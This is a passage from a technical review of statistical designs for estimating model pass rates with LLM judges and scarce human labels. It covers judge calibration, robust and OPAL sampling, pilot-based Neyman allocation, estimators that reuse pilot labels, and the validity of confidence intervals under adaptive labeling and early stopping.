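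Better calibration explains at most part of why softening helped. Softening reduced the gap between average scores and average human labels in 20 settings, but in one preference setting the squared error fell even though this gap widened. Softening changes both calibration and how concentrated the labels are, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

### Why average calibration is not the property that matters

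Let u be the true expected squared error on an item and û the value implied by the judge's confidence. If the evaluator labels items in proportion to √û, the variance of active inference times the number of labels in a large pool is

E[√û] × E[u/√û]

Overconfidence does not harm the choice of items when it is equally strong on all of them. If û is a quarter of u on every item, for example, the factor of four cancels. Overconfidence does harm when û is close to zero on some items and u is not, because the second average then becomes very large.

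The usual summary, average calibration error, instead measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, averaged over the items. The table shows the results of applying the square-root rule and the stratified human mean to the example pool with four different judges.

| Probability reported for confident and unsure items | Average calibration error | Share of labels on confident items | Label-saving factor |
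|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.50 | 0 | 53% | 2.28 |
| 0.884 for every item | 0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 10.4 points | 72% | 1.92 |
| 0.99996 and 0.50 | 1.6 points | 5% | 0.39 |

A judge can be perfectly calibrated and still useless for selection if it gives every item the pool's average pass rate. One judge with a calibration error of 10 points nearly halves the labels needed, while another with an error of only 1.6 points more than doubles them. Changing an item's confidence score from 0.98 to 0.99996 barely affects average calibration, but it changes the item's probability of being labeled, relative to items the judge is unsure about, by a factor of more than 20.

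The judge in the last row still ranks every unsure item as more doubtful than every confident one, so ranking the items correctly is not enough either. Liu and colleagues' preference data contain a milder example. Qwen's scores formed better strata than Mistral's, but on AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena, reallocating labels by Qwen's uncertainty raised the error by 2.7 to 3.9%. Reallocating by Mistral's uncertainty changed it by less than half a percent.

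Verifying very high confidence also takes many human labels. If humans check 100 items from the most confident group and find no mistakes by the judge, its true error rate in that group could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 items and finding no mistakes, which is more than most evaluation budgets allow.

### How well judges' confidence locates their errors

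#### Stated confidence

The most direct test is to compare a judge's confidence on its right and wrong verdicts. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) does this for judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search query. In yes/no scoring, every model tested averaged above 95% confidence on both its right and its wrong verdicts, so these confidence scores give an evaluator almost no guidance about which items to label. When the judges erred, they mostly rated documents as more relevant than human assessors did.

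A judge that compared stories did better. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), the judge and human annotators decided which of two stories was more similar to a third and rated their confidence up to 5. When the judge's confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with the annotators no more often than chance, so those items needed human labels. The judge gave most items a 5. Among these, agreement was 95 to 97% when the annotators were also confident but much lower when they were not, so a rating of 5 did not separate easy items from ones that people found hard.

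*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) measured the calibration of ten leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 2,700 examples from AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether a source text supports a claim. With a plain scoring guide, the average calibration error ranged from 8.0 to 17.7 points. The five models that Hsiao classes as post-2025, the latest of which is GPT-5.4, averaged 11.0 points, not much better than the 11.3 averaged by the five older models.

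Changing the prompt helped more than switching to a newer generation of models. Hsiao warned each judge that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both answers before deciding. Calibration error fell for every model, to between 3.3 and 13.5 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from the warning. Arguing for both answers did little for calibration on its own, but it spread the scores more widely, which can help an evaluator form strata when a judge would otherwise give most items the same score. The revised prompt slightly reduced the accuracy of the older models and slightly raised that of the newer ones. Hsiao did not test whether the prompt improves the choice of items for labeling.

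Calibration figures also transfer poorly between tasks. GPT-4o's calibration error was 8.0 points in Hsiao's test with the plain guide, but 39 to 47 points in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), depending on how the confidence was obtained. In the latter, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly reported confidence of 90 to 100% but were right far less often than that. An evaluator cannot assume that a judge that is well calibrated on a published benchmark will also be well calibrated on a new pool.

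#### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an evaluator can use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the judge's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these probabilities are not interchangeable with the model's stated confidence, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

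Evaluators can no longer choose between stated confidence and token probabilities for many commercial models. Hsiao found that Google withdrew token probabilities starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, that Anthropic never offered them, and that OpenAI provided them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Hsiao could compare the two signals on OpenAI models that scored news summaries. Agreement between stated confidence and expert ratings improved steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while agreement for scores based on token probabilities rose and fell. Evaluators who use open-weight judges can still obtain both signals and test them on past labels.

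#### Repeated votes

Another option is to run the same model several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the token probability that the model assigned to its answer being true. With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence did best on another measure, which tracks the error rate when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. The model was answering questions rather than judging answers, so this is weak evidence about judges. Still, it suggests that humans should check some of the items on which a judge's repeated votes agree.

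#### Agreement among different judges

Using several judges helps less than the number of judges suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Ten open-weight judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 judges with unrelated errors.

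The overlap was greater among frontier models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, this correlation implies that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Two such judges would disagree on only about 6% of the pairs, and when they agreed, both would be wrong about 5% of the time. An evaluator who assumed that the judges were almost certainly right when they agreed would repeat the failure in the example pool, with a higher hidden error rate.

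*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. On 92 items that one judge got wrong, three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, while 27.5% would be expected if errors were independent.

### Setting a minimum labeling probability

The simplest repair is to mix in uniform sampling, as Zrnic and Candès do in their batch procedure. If a share τ of the probability is uniform, every item's labeling probability is at least τ times what it would be under uniform sampling alone. Each term in the labeling part of the variance is then at most 1/τ times as large as under uniform sampling. With τ = 0.5, this part of the variance is at most twice that of plain PPI with uniform sampling, however wrong the judge's confidence is.

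That guarantee requires no labels or assumptions about the judge, but it does not ensure an improvement over human labels alone. In the example pool, twice the variance of uniform PPI is 0.131, which corresponds to a factor of 0.78. The actual result is usually much better than this bound. With the overconfident judge, the confident items get 5% of the labels. Mixing this half and half with the uniform share of 80% raises their share to 42.5% and the factor from 0.39 to 2.19. With a perfectly calibrated judge, the same mixing lowers the factor only from 2.28 to 2.11.

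An evaluator can also put the floor on the uncertainty score. The GLIDE library replaces any value of √(p(1 − p)) below 0.05 with 0.05, as Liu and colleagues describe. The largest possible value is 0.5, so when the target is a simple average, every item's chance of a label is at least a tenth of the highest chance. This floor affects only probabilities above about 0.9975, so it doesn't change the best rule for the example pool. With the overconfident judge, it raises the confident group's share to 29% and the factor to 1.77.

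Both floors have a weakness, because the evaluator must set them without knowing how wrong the judge is. A high floor gives up some of the gain when the judge's confidence is accurate, and a low floor may not prevent the loss when it is inaccurate.

### Robust sampling

Li, Zrnic and Candès, in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the amount of caution from data. Their method defines a path of sampling rules from the judge-guided rule to uniform sampling, all with the same expected number of labels. Let t be the position on this path, with 0 for the judge-guided rule π and 1 for uniform sampling. The path they recommend is geometric:

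π_t(x) ∝ π(x)^(1 − t)

Raising the probabilities to a power shrinks extreme ratios the most. In the overconfident example, an unsure item is 76 times as likely to get a label as a confident one. The ratio falls to 8.7 at t = 0.5 and to 3.6 at t = 0.71, which is the ratio under the best rule.

To choose t, the evaluator collects a first batch of labels, called a burn-in, and uses it to fit a model ê²(x) of the judge's squared error. The evaluator then picks the t that minimizes the average of ê²(x)/π_t(x), the part of the variance that depends on the sampling rule. If the estimated t converges to the best one, the estimator's large-sample variance is provably no higher than under either uniform sampling or the original rule, and it is lower than under both when the best t lies strictly between the values that give those two rules.

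If the evaluator sets the original labeling probabilities in proportion to ê and then uses ê to test them, the test cannot show that ê is wrong. The calculation always selects t = 0, because those probabilities are optimal when ê is correct.

Li and colleagues therefore allow for mistakes in ê². They consider every set of changes to the estimated squared errors whose total size, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, is at most c. They then choose the t that works best against the most damaging set. For a given rule, the worst case has a simple form:

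sum of ê²(x)/π_t(x) + c × √(sum of 1/π_t(x)²)

The second term penalizes small labeling probabilities. When c is zero, the rule relies entirely on the error model. As c grows, the penalty dominates and the rule moves toward uniform sampling. The evaluator chooses c by cross-validation on the burn-in labels.

The experiments compared the robust method with judge-guided and uniform sampling, using the same predictions for all three and 500 trials per setting. On the Pew survey about approval of Biden's messaging, a predictor trained on little data made judge-guided sampling less efficient than uniform sampling, while the robust method was more efficient than both. The robust method chose rules close to uniform when the burn-in was very small, and moved toward the judge-guided rule as the burn-in grew. The results on census incomes were similar.

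Three further tests used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts humans labeled. They estimated the share of right-leaning articles, the effect of hedging words on politeness, and the share of headlines containing misinformation. Sampling in proportion to one minus the stated confidence often gave wide intervals, because some texts had very small labeling probabilities. The robust method was almost never worse than either alternative and was sometimes much better.

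In a simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels, the error model predicted errors of 0.5 in one region, where they were about 1, and 2.5 elsewhere, where they were about 2. The 1,400 labels chosen by judge-guided sampling were as useful as 1,213 drawn uniformly, a loss of 13%. Those chosen by robust sampling were as useful as 1,491 drawn uniformly, a gain of 6.5%.

The theorem applies to large samples and requires an error model good enough to find the best t. That requirement is hard to meet when the judge is overconfident, because its confident mistakes are rare and a small burn-in may contain none. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor choice of c can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it. The guarantee covers only comparisons with other versions of active inference, and on AttributedQA the method beat uniform sampling but rarely beat the stratified human mean.

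### Learning a smooth labeling policy

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, replace the fixed path with a flexible curve. OPAL stands for Optimized Policy for Allocation of Labels. It makes the labeling probability a smooth function of the judge's uncertainty u:

log(1/π(x)) = β₁h₁(u) + β₂h₂(u) + … + β_B h_B(u)

The functions h are splines, which join polynomial pieces into a smooth curve, and the coefficients β set the curve's shape. The evaluator chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of c(x)/π(x), where c(x) is the item's estimated contribution to the variance, while keeping the expected number of labels within the budget and every probability at or below 1. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can find the best solution.

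Items with similar uncertainty get similar labeling probabilities, so a few erratic scores have limited effect. The curve can also flatten at either end if extreme uncertainties need different treatment, so the evaluator need not choose a mixing weight in advance. Ma and Candès prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples even though the learned policy depends on the whole pool, which justifies the usual confidence intervals.

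A test of OPAL used 19,596 chest X-rays and an image classifier's predictions to estimate how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between patients under 40 and older patients. The labeling budget ranged from 10% to 20% of the X-rays, with 500 trials at each level. OPAL's estimates were more precise than those from PPI with uniform sampling or from active inference with half of its sampling probability spread uniformly. At best, they were as precise as estimates from nearly three times as many human labels without predictions. OPAL's estimates also varied less from trial to trial.

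Some of this advantage probably comes from how OPAL divides labels between age groups, which has little to do with repairing confidence. Only a fifth of the patients were under 40, and few of those patients had the condition, so errors in that group had a large effect on the odds ratio. The published counts imply that a younger patient should be about seven times as likely to get a label as an older one with the same uncertainty. OPAL takes this into account, while the active baseline sampled the age groups in proportion to their size. There is no such imbalance to exploit when estimating a single model's pass rate, although Ma and Candès report that smooth policies can also help when the target is a simple average.

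OPAL's main limitation is that it can perform poorly when the judge is overconfident. The batch version calculates the expected error from the judge's own probability, as f(x)(1 − f(x)). Smoothing reduces random noise in that estimate, but if the judge is too confident on a whole group of items, the estimate for the group stays too low and the optimization gives it too few labels. Because OPAL can choose uniform sampling, its policy is never worse than uniform under the estimated errors, but it can be much worse under the true errors.

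The table shows this on the example pool. The figure for robust sampling is a best case because it assumes the evaluator already knows the true error rates.

| Design on the example pool | Factor when the judge reports 0.98 | Factor when it reports 0.99996 |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule, no safeguard | 2.28 | 0.39 |
| Uncertainty floor of 0.05 | 2.28 | 1.77 |
| Half uniform | 2.11 | 2.19 |
| Robust sampling, error rates known | 2.28 | 2.28 |
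| OPAL, using only the judge's own uncertainty | 2.28 | 0.39 |
| Proportional strata | 1.56 | 1.56 |

Half-uniform mixing recovers most of the possible gain in both columns without information about the judge's errors. Proportional strata save fewer labels here but are unaffected by the overstated confidence.

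## Is a pilot sample worth its labels?

A pilot is a first batch of human labels that the evaluator uses to decide where the remaining labels go. It can reveal strata where the judge is confident but humans disagree with it, which can't be found from the judge's scores alone. But in an evaluation with a few hundred labels, a pilot usually provides only a handful per stratum, and quotas based on so few labels have mostly done worse than quotas based on the judge's scores alone. The best results so far come from starting with the score-based quotas and moving them only part of the way toward the pilot-based ones.

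Pilot labels also count toward the final estimate. In the example pool, a proportional pilot of up to about 260 of the 400 labels would give neither group more labels than the best split does. But a pilot adds an annotation round, because raters must finish it before the evaluator can assign the remaining labels. Its estimates of variation are also noisy. Once its outcomes influence the later quotas, the plain average of all the labels in a stratum becomes biased.

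### How little a few labels show

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation within each stratum. If k of m yes/no labels are failures, the estimated variance is

k(m − k) / (m(m − 1))

With five labels, the estimated standard deviation can therefore only be 0, 0.45 or 0.55. With ten, the two lowest possible values are 0 and 0.32. The table shows how often all the pilot labels in a stratum are the same, which makes the estimate zero.

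| True pass rate in the stratum | True standard deviation | All 5 labels the same | All 10 labels the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.14 | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.30 | 59% | 35% |
| 77% | 0.42 | 27% | 7% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 6% | 0.2% |

In the example pool, ten labels on the confident items give an estimate of either 0 or at least 0.32, when the true value is 0.14. For the unsure items, even five labels nearly always give 0.45 or 0.55, close to the true value of 0.50. A small pilot is therefore more accurate on items where the judge already reports doubt than on confident items, where the evaluator most needs a check.

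If the pilot happens to find no failures in a stratum, Neyman allocation gives that stratum no further labels. Suppose an evaluator with 400 labels spends 80 on a proportional pilot, 64 of them on confident items. All 64 pass in 27% of such pilots. When that happens, the remaining 320 labels go to the unsure items, the confident stratum's estimated pass rate stays at 100%, and the overall estimate is about 0.900 instead of 0.884. The margin of error is also too small, because its formula treats the confident stratum as having no variation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in that stratum, the pilot would need 149 labels there.

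One fix is to return to proportional allocation whenever any stratum has an estimate of zero. This is safe, but it can make the pilot pointless. With ten pilot labels on the confident items, the evaluator would return to proportional allocation at least 82% of the time, even though unequal allocation would help a lot in that pool. Liu and colleagues used this fallback in their experiments. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, at least one of the 40 strata had an estimate of zero in all 2,000 simulated pilots, so the pilot never changed the quotas.

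### When Neyman allocation loses to an equal split

*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) studies experiments that divide people between a treatment and a control group. The same arithmetic applies to dividing labels between two strata of equal size. The best split, which requires knowing the two standard deviations exactly, can at most halve the variance of an equal split, while a split based on bad estimates can increase it without limit.

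An equal split is ideal when the two groups have equal standard deviations, so Neyman allocation does worse than an equal split when the standard deviations are similar and the pilot is noisy. The table gives the ratios of the two standard deviations for which this happens. Each pilot is divided evenly between the groups.

| Distribution of outcomes | Pilot of 20 | Pilot of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.81 to 1.23 |
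| Strongly skewed (chi-squared, one degree of freedom) | 0.49 to 2.22 | 0.64 to 1.61 |

The typical losses are modest. With a pilot of 20 and equal standard deviations, Neyman allocation raised the squared error by 2.9% for normal outcomes, 17% for the skewed ones and up to 26% for distributions with heavier tails. With a pilot of 50, the increases were 1.5%, 6.4% and up to 13%.

The skewed distribution does worse because of its kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. High kurtosis makes a standard deviation hard to estimate from a small sample. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed outcomes, while for pass/fail labels it is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 48 at a pass rate of 98%. Small pilots therefore estimate the standard deviation poorly in strata where nearly all items pass or nearly all fail, even though pass/fail labels have no extreme values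 in the ordinary sense.

Cai and Rafi also examined the first ten completed experiments in a registry of economics trials. In nine of them, the treatment and control groups had broadly similar standard deviations, so a small pilot would probably not have helped. The exception was a savings program in the Philippines, where one outcome varied 3.13 times as much in one group as in another. But a few very large balances produced most of that variation, and the pilot would have needed about 475 people for Neyman allocation to beat an equal split.

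The most promising of the three simulated remedies was to raise the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, an estimated ratio of 4 becomes 2. This moves the allocation toward an equal split, and it kept more of the gain than the other remedies when the standard deviations differed. It doesn't help when the estimate is zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

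### How far to trust a pilot, and how large to make it

A fixed power shrinks a reliable estimate as much as an unreliable one. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, instead makes the adjustment depend on the size of the pilot. The method computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the intervals. For outcomes between 0 and 1, each interval extends from the pilot estimate by

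√(2 ln(4/α) / (m − 1))

in both directions, where m is the number of pilot labels in the group and α is the allowed error rate, such as 5%. The interval is then cut off at 0 and 0.5, the lowest and highest possible standard deviations. After a very small pilot, both intervals run from 0 to 0.5, the midpoints are equal, and the method splits the sample equally. As the pilot grows, the split approaches Neyman allocation.

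Suppose two strata of equal size have pass rates of 98% and 50%, and a pilot of 100 labels in each estimates both standard deviations correctly. The intervals for the standard deviations run from 0 to 0.44 and from 0.20 to 0.50. Their midpoints are 0.22 and 0.35, so the second stratum gets 62% of the remaining labels, compared with 78% under Neyman allocation. This cautious split achieves nearly two thirds of the possible reduction in variance. With fewer than 36 pilot labels in each stratum, the method would have kept an equal split. Yamin also gives tighter intervals for yes/no outcomes, which let the method move away from an equal split with fewer pilot labels.

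In simulations based on four field experiments, with pilots of 30 to 500 people, the cautious rule never did noticeably worse than equal assignment. Neyman allocation based directly on a pilot of 30 had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because it sometimes left a group with no observations. In a stratified design, its average loss was 72%. With a pilot of 500, the cautious rule achieved 47% of the possible gain in that design, compared with 31% for direct Neyman allocation. But the possible gain was small, because equal assignment had only 5.6% more variance than the ideal.

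For a total budget of n, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3), or about 100 observations out of 1,000. This size comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance, so it is a rough guide rather than an exact optimum. A budget of 400 implies a pilot of about 54, or 27 per group, which is too few for the general version of the cautious rule to react. Dividing the same pilot among ten strata would leave about five labels in each. The theory therefore supports using pilots in large evaluations with few strata, and mostly supports leaving the allocation alone in small ones.

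### Three ways to reuse the pilot's labels

Stratum k contains N_k items. Humans label m_k of them in the pilot, and these labels average ȳ_A. In the second round, humans label q_k of the remaining items, and these labels average ȳ_T. Liu and colleagues compare three ways to combine the two averages.

Completion counts each pilot label once and uses the second-round average for every item outside the pilot:

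C_k = { m_k ȳ_A + (N_k − m_k) ȳ_T } / N_k

Composite gives the pilot average some additional weight, which the evaluator fixes in advance:

c_k ȳ_A + (1 − c_k) C_k, with c_k = m_k (N_k − n_k) / { n_k (N_k − m_k) }

Here n_k is the number of labels the stratum would get if the evaluator allocated the whole budget proportionally. Pooling simply averages all the labels:

(m_k ȳ_A + q_k ȳ_T) / (m_k + q_k)

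In each case, the overall estimate weights the strata by their share of the pool.

The table illustrates the difference for one stratum of 100 items with five pilot labels and a proportional quota of 25. It shows the pilot labels' total weight in the stratum's estimate.

| Labels in the second round | Completion | Composite | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
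| 35 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Completion is unbiased whatever the pilot finds, because the second round is a random sample of the items outside the pilot. But it makes poor use of the pilot labels, which represent only themselves. If the pilot takes P of L labels from a pool of N items, and all allocation is proportional, the squared error is

(1 − P/N) / (1 − P/L)

times that of a one-round sample. For a fifth of 250 labels and a pool of 1,000, this is 0.95/0.80, an increase of 19%.

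Composite avoids this loss when the second-round quota is proportional, and its fixed weights keep it unbiased when the quota is not proportional. Its drawback is that individual labels can have very unequal weights. With five labels in the second round, each counts four times as much as a pilot label.

Pooling gives every label in a stratum equal weight. This is efficient, and it is unbiased as long as the evaluator sets q_k before seeing the pilot's outcomes. If the outcomes determine q_k, they also determine how much the pilot counts in the pooled pass rate. Suppose 90 of the 100 items would pass, and the evaluator adds only five labels if all five pilot items pass, but 35 if any fail. All five pass 58% of the time, and the pooled pass rate then averages 94.7%, because the perfect pilot makes up half the sample. Otherwise it averages 88.9%, which is closer to 90% because the pilot makes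 up only an eighth of the sample. The overall average is 92.3%, more than two points too high. In the same case, Completion and Composite both average exactly 90%.

### Learned quotas compared with the judge's quotas

Liu and colleagues tested these designs on the 19 AttributedQA systems. They used 50 of each system's 250 labels for a proportional pilot, with five in each of the ten strata, and compared several rules for allocating the other 200. The score-only rule used the judge's stated uncertainty and none of the pilot's outcomes. The learned rule used the square root of the standard deviation of the judge's errors in the pilot. Taking the square root moderates extreme values, an approach similar to Cai and Rafi's remedy.

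With learned quotas, Pooling beat a one-round proportional sample on 14 of the 19 systems, Composite beat it on one, and Completion beat it on none. Score-only quotas with Pooling beat the proportional sample on 17 systems and beat learned quotas with Pooling on all 19, so Pooling's 14 wins with learned quotas are not good evidence that the pilot found the right strata.

Learned quotas did badly even on the systems where a pilot seemed most needed. On "Post + reranking", where the judge overrates the top stratum, score-only quotas with Pooling raised the squared error by 25% compared with proportional sampling, and learned quotas raised it by 86%. The reason may be that the pilot takes too few labels. That stratum's true pass rate is 77%, and at that rate five labels all come out positive about a quarter of the time (see the table of small samples). The pilot then appears to confirm the judge's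 confidence.

Without a pilot, allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty raised this system's error by 72% and helped only 13 systems. With a pilot, the score-only rule raised the error by 25% and helped 17 systems. The improvement came from allocating a fifth of the labels proportionally, which guaranteed every stratum at least five labels, and not from the pilot's outcomes, which the rule ignores. An evaluator can guarantee the same minimum in a single round, with no delay and no bias from pooling.

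Averaging quotas worked better than choosing between them. The table compares rules for the last 200 labels, all with Pooling. An error ratio below 1 means the rule had a lower squared error than score-only quotas.

| Rule for the second round | Systems with lower error than score-only quotas | Median error ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0 of 19 | 1.096 | 1.023 to 1.716 |
| Half learned, half proportional | 8 of 19 | 1.016 | 0.836 to 1.259 |
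| Half learned, half score-only | 17 of 19 | 0.926 | 0.866 to 1.061 |

The pilot therefore contained useful information, even though following it fully was a mistake. Averaging the two quotas helped, probably because the judge and the pilot tend to assign too few labels to different strata. A stratum's variance rises steeply when it has very few labels, and averaging prevents this unless both quotas are low. Both can be low when the judge is confident but wrong and the pilot happens not to catch the errors. The two exceptions to the improvement were the two reranking systems.

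The success of averaged quotas depends on Pooling. With the same quotas, the unbiased Composite estimator had 11 to 33% more squared error than Pooling with score-only quotas. Under fully learned quotas, the bias from Pooling reached 1.83 percentage points, which is large compared with the standard error from 250 uniformly drawn labels in such a pool, at most about 2.7 points. The squared errors above include this bias, so averaged quotas are a reasonable choice for a point estimate, but ordinary confidence intervals around it are unreliable.

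On the preference datasets, the half-learned, half-score-only rule beat score-only quotas in one of eight settings, the Chatbot Arena average with Qwen's scores, where it reduced the error by 1.4%. In the others it raised the error by up to 9%. A better allocation could reduce the error only slightly on most of these datasets, and the pilots had only about two to five labels per stratum. Fully learned quotas with Pooling raised the error by as much as 60% compared with proportional sampling.

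### Starting with 200 labels

An evaluator can also use a pilot to adjust each item's probability of being labeled. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) test this in a "cold start", where the evaluator has no labels for the task. Humans, or another expensive rater, score the first 200 items without any selection. The evaluator then uses these labels to set up a policy that chooses among later items, based partly on what each kind of rating costs.

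The 200 labels are used to fit a simple curve, known as Platt scaling, that converts the judge's scores G into calibrated probabilities. Once G is calibrated, the expected squared error on an item is G(1 − G). The labels also provide estimates of a few overall quantities, such as the variance of the ratings and the judge's average error. Estimating so few numbers is much easier than estimating a separate standard deviation in each of ten strata. But a smooth curve cannot identify a kind of item on which the judge is confidently wrong if those items have scores like any others.

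At the end, the method combines the average of the first 200 labels with the estimate from the later ones. If V_b and V_a are their estimated variances, the combined estimate is

(V_a × burn-in average + V_b × later estimate) / (V_a + V_b)

so the more precise part gets more weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the result as unbiased. That is exact only for weights fixed in advance. Here the first 200 labels help to set their own weight, as in Pooling, although with 200 labels the bias is probably small.

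One test used human labels from an AttributedQA system. Another used Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, with a larger AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, as the expensive rater instead of a human. After the burn-in, the learned policies consistently beat using the expensive rater alone. But on both datasets, choosing items by expected error was only slightly better than sampling uniformly at a well-chosen rate, because the estimated uncertainty varied little between items. The advantage was larger on a version of the Arena data that kept only the top and bottom quarters of items by estimated uncertainty.

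The learned policy often fell well short of an ideal policy based on the judge's actual error on every item. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this gap as a reason to improve uncertainty estimates, but no estimate made before labeling could close it entirely. In the example pool, an evaluator who knew the actual error on every item, including which 2% of the confident items had failed, would reach a label-saving factor of 5.9. An evaluator who knew only the true probabilities of error could reach at most 2.28.

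A burn-in also limits the total saving, because its labels are no more efficient than uniform human labeling. Suppose the burn-in uses 200 labels and the later policy needs half as many labels as uniform labeling for the same precision. Matching the precision of 400 uniform labels then takes 300 labels, 200 for the burn-in and 100 after it, which saves 25%. Matching 1,000 takes 600, which saves 40%.

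### Old labels in place of a pilot

Labels from an earlier evaluation can replace a pilot at no new annotation cost. Their outcomes are independent of the new sample, so using them to set the quotas does not bias the average in each stratum. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried this approach, using Chatbot Arena data on other pairs of models to set up the policy for comparing GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The policy reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. The absolute improvement was larger than with a 200-label burn-in.

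That was a favorable case because the old and new data came from the same site and had the same two raters. An update to the judge can change what its confidence means, and new instructions to raters can change how much their labels vary. Old labels may also be a selected sample. HelpSteer3, for example, lacks the most disputed cases, so its labels could make a new, unfiltered evaluation look less variable than it is. If an earlier active design chose the items, the evaluator has to use their labeling probabilities to weight the old labels before estimating anything from them.

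The evaluated model can change too. Suppose the old model passed 98% of the items on which the judge was confident, as in the example pool, but the new one passes only 90%. The quotas that were best for the old model give those items 53% of the labels, but the best share for the new model is 71%. Compared with proportional allocation, the old quotas reduced the variance by 32% for the old model but increase it by about 7% for the new one.

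Liu and colleagues recommend matching the judge, rater instructions, target and budget as closely as possible. They also advise choosing a design on one part of the old data and measuring its performance on another, because a design selected for doing well on a dataset will look better there than elsewhere. If an evaluator buys new labels just for this comparison, their cost is part of the cost of the evaluation, as it is for a pilot's labels.

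## Are confidence intervals still valid when labels are chosen adaptively?

Confidence intervals can remain valid when labels are chosen adaptively, as long as the evaluator sets each item's labeling probability before seeing its label. Early stopping is more dangerous, because an evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval and stops when the result looks good will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Anytime-valid intervals solve this problem, but the standard large-sample version is at least 55% wider than an ordinary interval for the same number of labels. Some adaptive designs produce intervals that are too narrow even if the evaluator checks only once. In Liu and colleagues' tests, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 75% of the time.

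### How repeated looks raise the error rate

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true score if the evaluator computes it once, at a number of labels fixed in advance. If the evaluator plans to collect 400 labels but also computes an interval after 200, the chance that at least one of the two intervals misses is about 8.3%. The second interval reuses the first 200 labels, so the two estimates have a correlation of 0.71, and both intervals miss in about 1.7% of evaluations. Each misses 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one misses is 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3%.

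The table continues this calculation for more looks, assuming equally spaced looks and normally distributed estimates.

| Number of looks | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If a developer keeps adding labels and rechecking an ordinary 95% confidence interval, the chance that the interval misses the true score at least once approaches 100%. Suppose the developer will release a model once the whole interval lies above 88%, and the true score is exactly 88%. The model wrongly passes 2.5% of the time if the developer checks the interval once, and about 10% of the time if the developer checks it ten times as labels come in.

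Stopping once the interval is narrow enough can also mislead. In the example pool, the first 20 labels on the confident items are all passes two times in three, and the ordinary interval is then the single point 100%. An evaluator who stops there misses the failures, about eight, that 400 labels would have contained.

### Why adaptive choice does not bias the estimate

In the sequential version of active statistical inference, item t contributes

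Δ_t = f_t(x_t) + (y_t − f_t(x_t)) × ξ_t/π_t

where ξ_t is 1 if a human labels the item and 0 otherwise. The judge f_t and the labeling probability π_t can depend on every earlier label, but not on y_t.

In the five-item case, item C's human label is 0, and its contribution averages 0 when π is 0.2. If earlier labels lead the evaluator to raise π to 0.4, the contribution becomes 0.9 − 0.9/0.4 = −1.35 when C is labeled and 0.9 when it isn't, so it still averages 0.4 × (−1.35) + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.

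If the items arrive as random draws from a population, each Δ_t has an expected value of θ given everything that came before. The running total of the errors Δ_t − θ is then a martingale, meaning its expected next change is always zero. The errors can depend on one another, but they are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances.

Zrnic and Candès use this structure to justify an ordinary confidence interval once the whole pool has been processed. Their theorem requires the judge and the sampling rule to stabilize. It also requires each term to be small compared with the total (the Lindeberg condition). Very low labeling probabilities can violate this condition because they produce a few very large terms.

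Two shortcuts invalidate the argument. The first is retraining the judge and then using it to recompute earlier contributions. The new judge was trained on the earlier labels, so its errors on them look too small. The second is making the weight of earlier labels depend on outcomes, which causes bias when the evaluator pools pilot labels under learned quotas.

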